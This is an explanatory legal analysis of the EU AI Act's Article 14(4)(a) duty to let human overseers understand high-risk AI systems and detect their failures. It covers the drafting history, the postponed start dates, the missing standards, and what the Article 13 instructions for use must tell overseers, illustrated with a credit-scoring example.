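# Enabling overseers to understand high-risk AI systems and detect their failures: Article 14(4)(a) of the EU AI Act

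## What is the duty, and when does it apply?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is a general law on AI that sets stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few demands on most other systems. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. Companies may sell and use them in the EU only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 covers human oversight. One part of it, Article 14(4)(a) ("point (a)"), deals with whether the people overseeing a system can understand it and notice when it fails.

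Point (a) requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to deliver it in a state that lets its human overseers properly understand its capabilities and limits. They must also be able to monitor the system while it runs, so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

This is a demanding requirement for AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a job applicant was treated unfairly. The hard question about point (a) is whether someone can know a system's limits and catch its failures without being able to follow its reasoning.

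Under Article 14(4), overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (point b); to interpret the output correctly (c); to decide in a particular case not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output (d); and to intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt (e). The last two depend heavily on point (a), because overseers must notice that something is wrong to know when to override or stop the system.

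Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Testing and good data should remove most faults before anyone uses the system. Oversight is partly a backstop for the rest, which will tend to include faults that nobody foresaw.

### Who owes the duty

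Suppose a software company builds a program that scores loan applicants and sells it to a bank. The company is the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. The bank assigns one of its credit officers to oversee the program. That officer is an overseer, shorthand for what Article 14 describes as a natural person to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight.

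An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of Commission guidelines on another part of the Act. A bank that wrote its own scoring program and used it on its customers would be both.

Point (a) binds the software company at the design stage. Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify suitable measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the loan example, a screen that warns the officer about an unusual application would be a built-in measure, while a monthly review of a sample of refusals would be a measure for the bank to carry out.

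The credit officer, however, works for the bank. The software company has to equip the officer to oversee the system, but it does not choose the officer or decide how many cases the officer must handle in a day. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that Article 26(2) sets specific competence and training requirements for deployers of high-risk systems, such as the bank. Neither the provider nor the deployer can make up for the other's failings, because the officer needs both a system whose failures are visible and enough time to look for them.

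Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions for use. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and must describe the human oversight measures and the system's capabilities and limitations. They must also state the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it is meant for, including the context and conditions. That statement helps determine which risks oversight must address, because Article 14(2) concerns risks that arise when deployers use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. If the company says its program is for scoring consumer loan applications, it has to equip the officer to oversee that use and any misuse it could reasonably have predicted, but not some quite different use.

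### Two routes to high-risk status

Point (a) applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a system can become one in two ways.

The first is through a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes credit scoring that can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, and certain uses of AI in recruitment, education, law enforcement and biometric identification. Article 6(3) exempts systems in these fields that pose no significant risk of harm. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives the example of a system that performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and must register the system in an EU database.

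The second route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU legislation on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body. One example in the Commission's overview is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The provider might then be the robot's maker, the deployer a hospital, and the overseer a surgeon.

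Point (a) has the same wording for both overseers, but their tasks differ. The surgeon is in the room, and some failures will show within seconds. The credit officer sees a number on a screen and may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays the loan. The officer may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### New dates, same wording

Nobody has to comply with point (a) yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as the credit-scoring program, and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products, such as the surgical robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

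The Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May, which cannot be right because both votes took place later.

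The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then a second one in August 2025. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, which explain its purpose, member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act relies on. On this account, starting on time would have added more in compliance costs than it was worth.

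In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the readiness of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law sets fixed dates instead. This gives companies a date to plan for, but point (a) will begin to bind providers in December 2027 even if no technical standard for human oversight has been agreed by then.

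The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13 or 14; its list of changes goes from Article 11 straight to Article 17. But it did change the scope of point (a) in several places.

- **Safety components.** AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar ends no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Some AI in regulated products will therefore fall outside the high-risk class, and outside point (a) with it.
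- **Overlap with product law.** Where product legislation already protects people at least as well, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 14. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The surgical robot could then end up answering to medical-device law on some points instead of the AI Act.
- **Machinery.** Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

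A company that turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the duty in point (a), but it may know little about how the system tends to fail. The amended Article 25 now expressly requires the original provider to pass on "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This should help the new provider, which cannot explain limitations to overseers unless it knows about them.

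The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. The recitals apply this to types and models, so one unit lawfully sold before the date exempts all later units of the same design. If our software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without ever having to comply with point (a). However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

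### The missing standards

A harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical specifications. A provider who follows one that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Only one of the harmonised standards planned for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

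EN 18286 is of little help with point (a). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its own work, so following the standard creates no presumption of conformity with the human oversight requirements. A separate standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft, and the German standards body DIN (2026) was taking public comments on it until 7 October 2026.

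Providers must comply with point (a) from the start date even if no such standard exists, but they will have to make their own case that they do. The lack of a standard affects some manufacturers more, because certain product laws let them skip the outside assessment if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission in their place, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so these manufacturers cannot use the option until a standard or specification covers it.

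## What do the words of Article 14(4)(a) demand?

Until a standard for human oversight exists, a provider has little to work from except the wording of Article 14(4)(a). In the current text on the European Commission's site, the provider must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to "duly monitor its operation". Most of the qualifying words resulted from negotiation, and the earlier drafts show what concessions the legislators were trading.

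### From "fully understand" to "properly understand"

Under the Commission's stricter 2021 proposal, overseers would have had to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it so that they could detect and address signs of failure "as soon as possible". In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments that changed "fully understand" to "sufficiently understand" and limited the duty to "relevant" capacities and limitations, but kept "as soon as possible". EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, shows the two versions side by side. By January 2024, negotiators had settled on "properly understand" and dropped "as soon as possible". Annotations in *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), the law firm Schoenherr's copy of the compromise text, attribute that version of point (a) to the Council.

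Taken literally, the earlier wording, "fully understand", might have kept opaque models out of high-risk uses, since even the engineers who build a large neural network cannot fully explain what it does. But the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a Harvard exercise on software that identifies students who need support, took a more lenient view and proposed to meet the requirement partly with counterfactual explanations. These tell a person what would have to change for the decision to come out differently, and people can use them without understanding the algorithm. Now that the text says "properly", it is much harder to argue that a system fails point (a) merely because nobody can trace its reasoning.

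The loss of "as soon as possible" probably matters more. Suppose a bank discovers in November that its loan-scoring program has been going wrong since March, because the program only lets staff check its accuracy once a year. The provider would have struggled to defend that design under the 2021 wording, but it has at least an argument under the final wording. The word "duly" still implies some urgency, as does Article 14(2)'s aim of preventing harm, because staff can't prevent harm that they discover months later.

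The wording also became weaker, because it used to describe a result and now describes a purpose. Overseers originally had to monitor the system "so that" they could detect signs of failure, and they now monitor it "including in view of" detecting failures. A provider could argue that it designed the system in good faith to allow detection, and that the law requires no more.

The duty became firmer after the 2021 draft, which required the oversight measures to enable the overseers to do their work. The final text requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables them to do it. A software company can still leave a monthly review to the bank, but it must deliver a program that the bank can review.

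### How much understanding, and how much monitoring?

On the most natural reading, understanding is "proper" when it is good enough for overseers to reduce the risks that Article 14(2) covers. The same test can settle which capacities and limitations are "relevant". If the loan program is less reliable for self-employed applicants, the credit officer needs to know, because someone could be denied a loan as a result. The officer does not need to know how many layers the neural network has. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) similarly interpret point (a) as requiring overseers to understand the system's limitations, but not necessarily every detail of it.

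A provider could abuse the word "relevant", since it has commercial reasons to regard its product's worst weaknesses as irrelevant. But relevance depends on the risks in Article 14(2), and an authority can judge those for itself.

"Duly monitor its operation" covers more than checking outputs one by one. The operation of a scoring program includes the data coming in, the scores going out and how both change over the months. Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14(4) for mentioning the system's output but never its input, though understanding the input can be just as important. The word "operation" is broad enough to include the input, and it needs to be, because a program that receives the wrong income figure may produce a wrong score that looks normal.

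An overseer who detects a failure must also be able to address it, though not necessarily to repair it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard the output and report the problem to the provider. The credit officer could likewise set a suspicious score aside, decide the case by hand and tell the software company.

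"As appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities listed in Article 14(4). Sterz and colleagues infer that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full, and that even which requirements apply depends on the case. This makes sense for the stop button in point (e), which matters more on a surgical robot than in a program that sorts CVs. It is harder to think of a high-risk system that nobody needs to understand or monitor. Proportionality can reasonably determine how much an overseer must know and how often they must check the system, but it can hardly reduce either to nothing. It can also require more oversight. Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a more autonomous system generally calls for more monitoring.

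### Anomaly, dysfunction and unexpected performance

The Act does not define any of these terms, but two other provisions help. Article 3(18) defines performance as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene, or to stop the system if it does not perform as intended. These suggest a working distinction, though it has no official standing.

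An *anomaly* is something unusual in the inputs or outputs, which may or may not be a mistake. Suppose the loan program gives thirty applicants the same score in one morning. The program may be faulty, or a local employer may have sent thirty people on the same salary to the bank. The officer has a reason to investigate but can't yet conclude that the program is faulty.

A *dysfunction* occurs when part of the system does not work as its designers intended. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example in its guide to human oversight of a smart insulin pump with a physical fault. The fault leads to a wrong blood reading, and the system proposes an unsuitable dose, though the software may have calculated correctly from that reading.

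*Unexpected performance* means that the system as a whole serves its purpose less well than the provider led people to expect, even if every part works as designed. Suppose the provider estimates from its tests that 3% of approved borrowers will default, but after a recession 8% do. The program still runs as designed, but it no longer separates good risks from bad ones as well as it did. The bank could have learned almost nothing from a single default, because no provider promises that its program will always be right. The bank also needs the 3% figure to notice the problem, so the provider's statement of expected accuracy helps it detect such failures.

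One fault can be all of these at once. If a data feed breaks and the program reads every applicant's existing debts as zero, the dysfunction produces anomalous scores and, eventually, more defaults than expected. The distinction is still useful because people find these failures in different ways. An officer may notice an odd case while handling it, and a technician may find a broken part by testing it, but a decline in performance usually shows only when someone counts outcomes over many cases. A provider that only helps overseers spot odd cases has therefore done just part of what point (a) requires.

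### Information, tools or results?

Point (a) could mean that the provider must *inform* overseers of what the system can and cannot do. It could also require working *tools* for detecting failures, such as a screen that displays error rates or flags strange inputs. Or it could require *results*, meaning that overseers can in fact detect the system's failures.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on rules for general-purpose AI, lists the usual methods for interpreting such texts. Lawyers consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions, the purpose, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have some practical effect.

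On point (a), AESIA's guide comes closest to the information reading. The guide is not binding, and the agency developed it with participants in a Spanish pilot scheme for trying out the Act's requirements. AESIA considers it essential that the people responsible for a system can understand its capabilities and limitations "in detail", which sounds stricter than "properly". But for measures to achieve this, it only refers readers to its companion guide on transparency, specifically to Article 13(3)(b), which covers what the instructions for use must contain about the system's characteristics. The guide lists no separate measure for monitoring under point (a).

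*Effet utile* counts against reading point (a) as requiring only information, because Article 13 already obliges the provider to describe the system's capabilities and limitations, and point (a) would then add very little. The word "enabled" also fits this reading poorly. Suppose the instructions warn that the loan program is unreliable when an applicant's income data are more than six months old, but the officer's screen does not show the date of the data. The officer would know about the limitation but be unable to use that knowledge.

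AESIA's guide as a whole does give overseers more than a manual, but it does so under Article 14(1) rather than Article 14(4)(a). There, AESIA expects the provider to supply an interface that lets staff, including non-technical staff, monitor the running system, which is effectively what the tools reading requires. In the guide's example of a system for granting social aid, the officials in charge can see how accurately the system predicts which families end up in social exclusion and how consistently it treats similar families.

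The tools reading fits the text better. Article 14(1) mentions "human-machine interface tools", and the opening words of Article 14(4) concern how the provider supplies the system itself. Recent papers tend to assume a similar reading. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which covers systems that act with some autonomy, matches point (a) to a design requirement called inspectability. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns point (a) into a checklist for hiring systems. One item is how often monitoring takes place, and how that frequency ensures "timely and accurate detection". The legislators dropped "as soon as possible", but people who try to apply the provision still seem to need some notion of speed.

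A tool can work as designed and still be useless, though. If an alarm catches every bad score but also goes off for two hundred good ones a day, the credit officer will learn to ignore it. That alarm might count as compliance on the tools reading alone, but it should not under Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that this standard takes more than a human presence, because a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight.

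Sterz and colleagues give a fuller account of what "effectively" means. They argue that to reduce risk, an overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. All four conditions are necessary. An overseer who has a working stop button but cannot tell when to press it is ineffective. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles through long, uneventful shifts may lack the necessary self-control, because a normal person's mind would wander.

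Point (a) belongs mainly to the knowledge condition, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Overseers have epistemic access if they know that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. They can be unsure or ignorant of some things, as long as they know enough to achieve their purpose. This favours the results reading of point (a), because epistemic access depends on what the overseer actually knows. A provider can supply an accurate manual and a well-designed dashboard, and the overseer may still not realise that the system is failing.

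However, holding the provider responsible for everything an overseer misses would go too far. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research suggesting that over-reliance on machines stems partly from individual, motivational and organisational factors, which the deployer controls. The wording also points to an ability, and people who are able to do something still sometimes fail at it. Article 14(1) requires that people "can" oversee the system, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise treats Article 14(4) as a list of what overseers must be able to do.

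A different worry is that no provider could pass such a test for some systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises as naive the Act's assumption that overseers can follow an AI agent's relevant behaviour in real time. This may be a good criticism of the Act as policy, but it is a weaker argument about what the words mean. The phrase "when technically feasible" appears in Article 14(3)(a), where it qualifies only the measures that providers build into the system. Article 14(1) contains no such exception. Article 8(1) allows for the generally acknowledged state of the art, which might excuse a provider for not using a detection method that nobody has invented yet, but probably would not excuse selling a high-risk system that nobody can oversee.

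The most defensible position lies between requiring tools and requiring results. The provider must supply a system whose important failures are noticeable to the kind of overseers it specifies, given the training and working conditions it says they need. One missed failure would not prove a breach, but the provider would be in breach if suitable people with proper training and enough time still could not tell a failing system from a sound one. On this view, an authority could test compliance with real people, for instance by planting errors, which AESIA recommends as a way to counter automation bias.

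No court has yet had to choose between these readings. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to define effectiveness themselves, because Article 14(4) is too vague to settle its meaning. They contrast the concrete stop button in point (e) with the understanding of limitations in point (a), which is much more open to interpretation. They also warn that standards bodies working from such vague text may write standards that fail legal scrutiny.

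The Commission has not settled the matter either. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret Article 6, on which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that guidance on the compliance obligations is to follow. The draft mentions Article 14 in passing. According to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by involving a human, since the Act requires human oversight of systems in that class. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Cypriot repost of a Commission notice, lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers among the documents planned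 for 2026. Neither set of guidelines appears to have come out by early December.

### Who is in breach, and what is the fine?

Once the rules apply, an authority might find that the bank's credit officer never had a real chance of noticing that the loan program was failing. Who broke the law would then depend on why the officer had no such chance.

If the program gave no usable sign of its failures, the software company is in breach. Article 16(a) obliges providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. The company has to comply before it sells the program, so the authority need not wait until someone wrongly loses a loan. Article 16 also obliges the provider to demonstrate conformity on an authority's reasoned request. The company may find this difficult if it has never checked whether anyone can detect the program's failures.

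If the program was adequate but the bank gave the job to an untrained clerk, the bank breaches Article 26(2), which requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Parliament's 2023 amendment would have put some of this in Article 14(1) itself, by requiring overseers to have enough knowledge of AI and "the necessary support and authority" for the role. If the instructions for use call for a monthly review and the bank never carries it out, the bank also breaches Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow those instructions.

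Both companies can be in breach at once, for example if the program's design hides its errors and the bank leaves the officer no time to look for them. As an employee, the officer does not face a fine under the Act, because the relevant duties fall on the provider and the deployer.

Under Article 99(4), a breach of Article 16 or Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the lower amount is the limit. A large software company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital could face a fine in one country and none in another. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025,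 according to the European Parliament briefing, but authorities cannot fine anyone for breaching point (a) until that duty takes effect.

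## What must the instructions for use tell an overseer?

An overseer must know how a system is expected to perform before they can recognise unexpected performance. Under the Act, the provider sets that expectation in the instructions for use, and Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain.

An invented example helps show how useful each item is to an overseer. A consumer lender buys a credit-scoring system and makes about 400 loans a week with it. The provider states in the instructions that 5% of approved applicants will default. The lender doesn't learn whether a borrower has defaulted until twelve months after making the loan. A credit officer sees each application next to the system's score and can overrule the system.

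The table summarises the items, using the legal text on the European Commission's site, and applies them to this officer.

| Item | What the provider must state | What it gives the credit officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its identity and contact details | Someone to tell about a suspected failure |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | Grounds for rejecting a case the system is not meant for, such as a business loan |
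| (b)(ii) | Accuracy (with its metrics), robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | The 5% figure, and a warning that a recession could raise it |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in proper use or foreseeable misuse | A warning that, for example, the system may wrongly refuse people with foreign credit histories |
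| (b)(iv) | Any features that help to explain the output | Where to find the reasons for a score |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular people or groups, when appropriate | Whose scores need a closer look |
| (b)(vi) | Input specifications, or other relevant information about the training and test data, when appropriate | A way to spot bad input, such as an income figure that is too old |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output | What a score of 640 means as a chance of default |
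| (c) | Changes that the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment | A way to tell a planned update from a fault |
| (d) | The human oversight measures | The checks that the officer should make |
| (e) | Hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | A date after which the 5% figure may no longer hold |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | Past records to compare with an odd case |

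### Where the baseline comes from

Item (b)(ii) supplies most of the baseline, including the default rate that the lender can compare with its own results. It requires the accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, and the two may differ. For example, the provider may have tested the system on a large bank's customers, who are older than this lender's and have steadier incomes. If the provider copies that test result into the instructions, it has not told the lender what accuracy to expect.

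One figure is rarely enough. The default rate could stay at 5% while the system wrongly rejected hundreds of reliable applicants, because that rate only counts people who received loans. The officer also needs to know the usual approval rate to notice this problem.

A single performance figure can be misleading. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of AI products approved in Japan. One product, which looks for lesions in breast ultrasound images, had a sensitivity of 100% per case, meaning that it flagged every patient with a lesion. Its specificity was only 2.2%, so it also flagged nearly every patient without one.

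Several other items add to the baseline. Group performance figures under (b)(v) matter because an overall default rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate in one group. Input specifications under (b)(vi) let the officer notice a problem on the day it arises instead of a year later. After a planned change under (c), the old figures may no longer apply. The provider has some room to evade (b)(v) and (b)(vi) because they apply only "when appropriate", but a credit-scoring company would probably struggle to justify leaving out group performance when unfair refusals are among the main risks of its product.

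Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to state how far results may differ from 5% before someone should act. However, in its non-binding guide to transparency, AESIA (2025) expects the provider to document minimum acceptable values for its metrics, below which it may be necessary to retrain or even stop the system. For the lender, the right threshold depends partly on how many loans it makes, since a few extra defaults in one week may be due to chance.

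AESIA's reading of the list is less helpful on foreseeable risks because it treats (b)(iii) mainly as a safeguard against using the system for the wrong purpose. That provision also covers risks that arise when people use the system as the provider intended, which are the risks the officer will meet every day.

### A poor warning and a usable one

A provider could try to satisfy Article 13 with a sentence like this:

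> The system's performance may vary for applicants whose circumstances differ from those in the training data.

This is true of almost every AI system. The officer has never seen the training data, so the warning gives no hint about which applicants to worry about. A usable version might read:

> The system underestimates the risk for applicants who have been self-employed for less than two years. In our tests, 9% of approved applicants in this group defaulted within twelve months (180 of 2,000), compared with 5% of all approved applicants. The screen shows "new business" next to their names. When you see this label, disregard the score and assess the applicant's income from bank statements. If more than 10% of applications in any month carry the label, tell your risk manager, because we have not tested the system with such a high share of these applicants.

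The officer now knows the condition, the size of the effect, the sign to watch for and what to do. The sign has to be visible when the officer decides, because a default will not show for a year. The number of test cases also matters. If the provider had found 9 defaults among only 100 such borrowers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 16%, and the group might be hardly riskier than everyone else.

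Even in this version, the provider tells the officer to assess these applicants by hand but gives no evidence that officers do better than the system. A careful provider would also test that, or at least admit that it had not.

*Recital 72* supports this kind of concreteness by recommending illustrative examples, where appropriate, of a system's limitations and of its intended and precluded uses. The provider could describe a florist who opened a shop eight months ago, show the system's score, and explain why it is too favourable.

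Official guidance does not always meet this standard. In AESIA's social-aid example, the historical data mostly cover traditional families, so the agency wants the conditions of use to address equal treatment of single-parent families and other newer family structures. An official would then know which families may be affected, but not how much less accurate the predictions might be for a single parent or what to do about it.

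Providers also have reasons to prefer the vague version. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) point out in *AI Transparency Atlas* that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff, and that detailed disclosure can reveal commercially valuable choices about data and design. A competitor's salesperson could also use the new-business warning against the provider when selling to the lender.

Technical standards may eventually make vagueness harder. CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), a published standard, classifies the information people might need about an AI system. It has separate headings for intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, precluded uses and measurements taken while the system runs. However, it is a common vocabulary, and organisations can decide which elements suit their case. A provider could adopt every heading and still put a vague warning under "functional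 limitations".

The draft standard prEN 18229-2, part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is meant to contain requirements for transparency. It was still a draft on 3 November 2026, according to *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by the German engineering association VDE. Publication alone would not give providers a presumption of conformity, because the European Commission first reviews whether to cite a standard in the Official Journal, as its *General FAQ* explains.

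Readers looking up the draft should check its title as well as its number, because the numbering has changed. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an earlier project page, used the number prEN 18229-2 for a standard on accuracy and robustness. In December 2025, AESIA still listed logging, transparency and human oversight as a single draft, prEN 18229-1. These three topics are now separate parts, so a provider could follow the transparency part closely and still overlook what the overseer needs.

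### From the lender to the person at the screen

The Act makes the same division. Article 13(2) requires information that is comprehensible "to deployers", and the deployer here is a company, while Article 14(4)(a) concerns the officer. The provider might send a ninety-page document that the lender's risk department reads, understands and files. An officer who joins a year later may never see it, and nothing in Article 13 expressly requires anyone to pass it on.

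According to Recital 72, one aim of the instructions is to help deployers choose the right system. Instructions that do this well can be nearly useless to the officer. The person choosing a system works in purchasing or compliance and has weeks to compare products, while the officer reads the instructions after the lender has chosen, possibly with an applicant waiting on the phone.

The recital does give the officer some help. It says providers should consider the "needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers" and supply the instructions in a language those deployers can easily understand, as determined by the member state. A company's knowledge consists of what its staff know and what its records contain, so a provider that expects credit officers to use its system should arguably write for them. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13,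 notes that the instructions overlap heavily with the technical documentation but have a different audience, so providers must consider what deployers know before drafting.

AESIA goes further and recommends different language for different users. In the social-aid example, officials get information about the system in plain language, and technicians get it in technical terms. AESIA also expects the deployer to pass the provider's information on to the people in its organisation with some responsibility for the system.

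A provider can turn that recommendation into something closer to an obligation. Item (d) covers all the human oversight measures, including those left to the deployer. The provider could write a two-page guide for officers and specify as an oversight measure that every officer must receive it before using the system. Article 26(1) would then require the lender to comply.

A short guide also eases a tension in Article 13(2), which requires the instructions to be both "concise" and "complete". A complete account of the scoring system's weaknesses could run to dozens of pages. The provider can give the full account to the risk department, tell officers about the few limitations they are likely to meet, and show the new-business label on the screen only when it is relevant.

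### How complete is real documentation?

Providers do not yet have to write instructions under Article 13, so the best evidence comes from similar documents. Japanese package inserts are a close parallel because the law requires them and clinicians consult them first for information about a product. Kikuchi and colleagues reviewed the inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024.

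Nearly all the inserts gave some measure of performance, but few described the patients it was measured on. For tests of the software on its own, none of the 20 reported the age, sex, and nationality or ethnicity of the patients, and 16 gave only the number of cases. A hospital with many elderly patients could not tell whether the stated accuracy applied to them. The insert for a program that finds similar past scans gave almost no baseline, reporting only that the program had met a 70% success criterion on 30 cases.

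The insert for one program that looks for lung nodules reported results separately for four brands of scanner. The program found about the same share of nodules on Siemens and Canon machines, but it raised 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens machines and 1.3 on Canon machines. A radiologist who sees three false alarms per patient can use those figures to judge whether this is normal for the hospital's equipment.

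Documentation in the United States has similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth came with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% of the public summaries reported race or ethnicity. Makers reported a plan for future changes, the American counterpart of item (c), for only 16.7% of the devices, though some may not have planned any changes.

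Reporting used to be worse. An older review of 692 devices, cited in *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, found data on race or ethnicity for only 3.6% of them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which includes devices from before 2020, found that 95.5% did not report the demographic characteristics of the people studied. It also acknowledges that the public summaries may omit information that makers submitted to the FDA. Hospitals may also receive fuller manuals, so clinicians are probably told more than these figures suggest.

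Model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside AI models, are a looser comparison to instructions for use. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 of them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Across these cards and the documentation of five leading commercial models, information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

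This pattern is worrying for point (a), because developers seem to document most fully what they know from building the model, while an overseer mainly needs to know where it fails. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large 2024 analysis with similar findings, in which sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Developers publish most of these cards voluntarily, for other developers, and a legal duty should produce better ones.

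There is much less evidence on whether readers understand such documents. MetaGAI also cites a 2022 study in which interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behaviour better. That favours letting the officer try out a few invented applicants over handing out a longer document, but the study is old and does not show that anyone caught more errors. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, hypothesise that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers few ways to assess the device, and they leave this for others to test. A provider could run its own test quite cheaply by giving ten credit officers the instructions and asking what they would do with a florist's application.

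### Limitations that nobody knows about

Even excellent instructions can cover only what the provider knows or could foresee. The wording is slightly inconsistent, since (b)(ii) refers to "known and foreseeable" circumstances and (b)(iii) to "known or foreseeable" ones. A strict reading of (b)(ii) would let a provider leave out a foreseeable problem that it had never encountered. The better reading is that the provider must cover both known and foreseeable problems, because otherwise it could reduce its duties by testing less.

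Even a diligent provider will not foresee every failure. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft standard on logging, includes a note that providers may not have identified a system's risks before putting it on the market. Suppose a website starts teaching people which answers raise their credit score and sends them to the lender. The applications look excellent, the system approves them, and the instructions contain no warning because nobody had thought of this.

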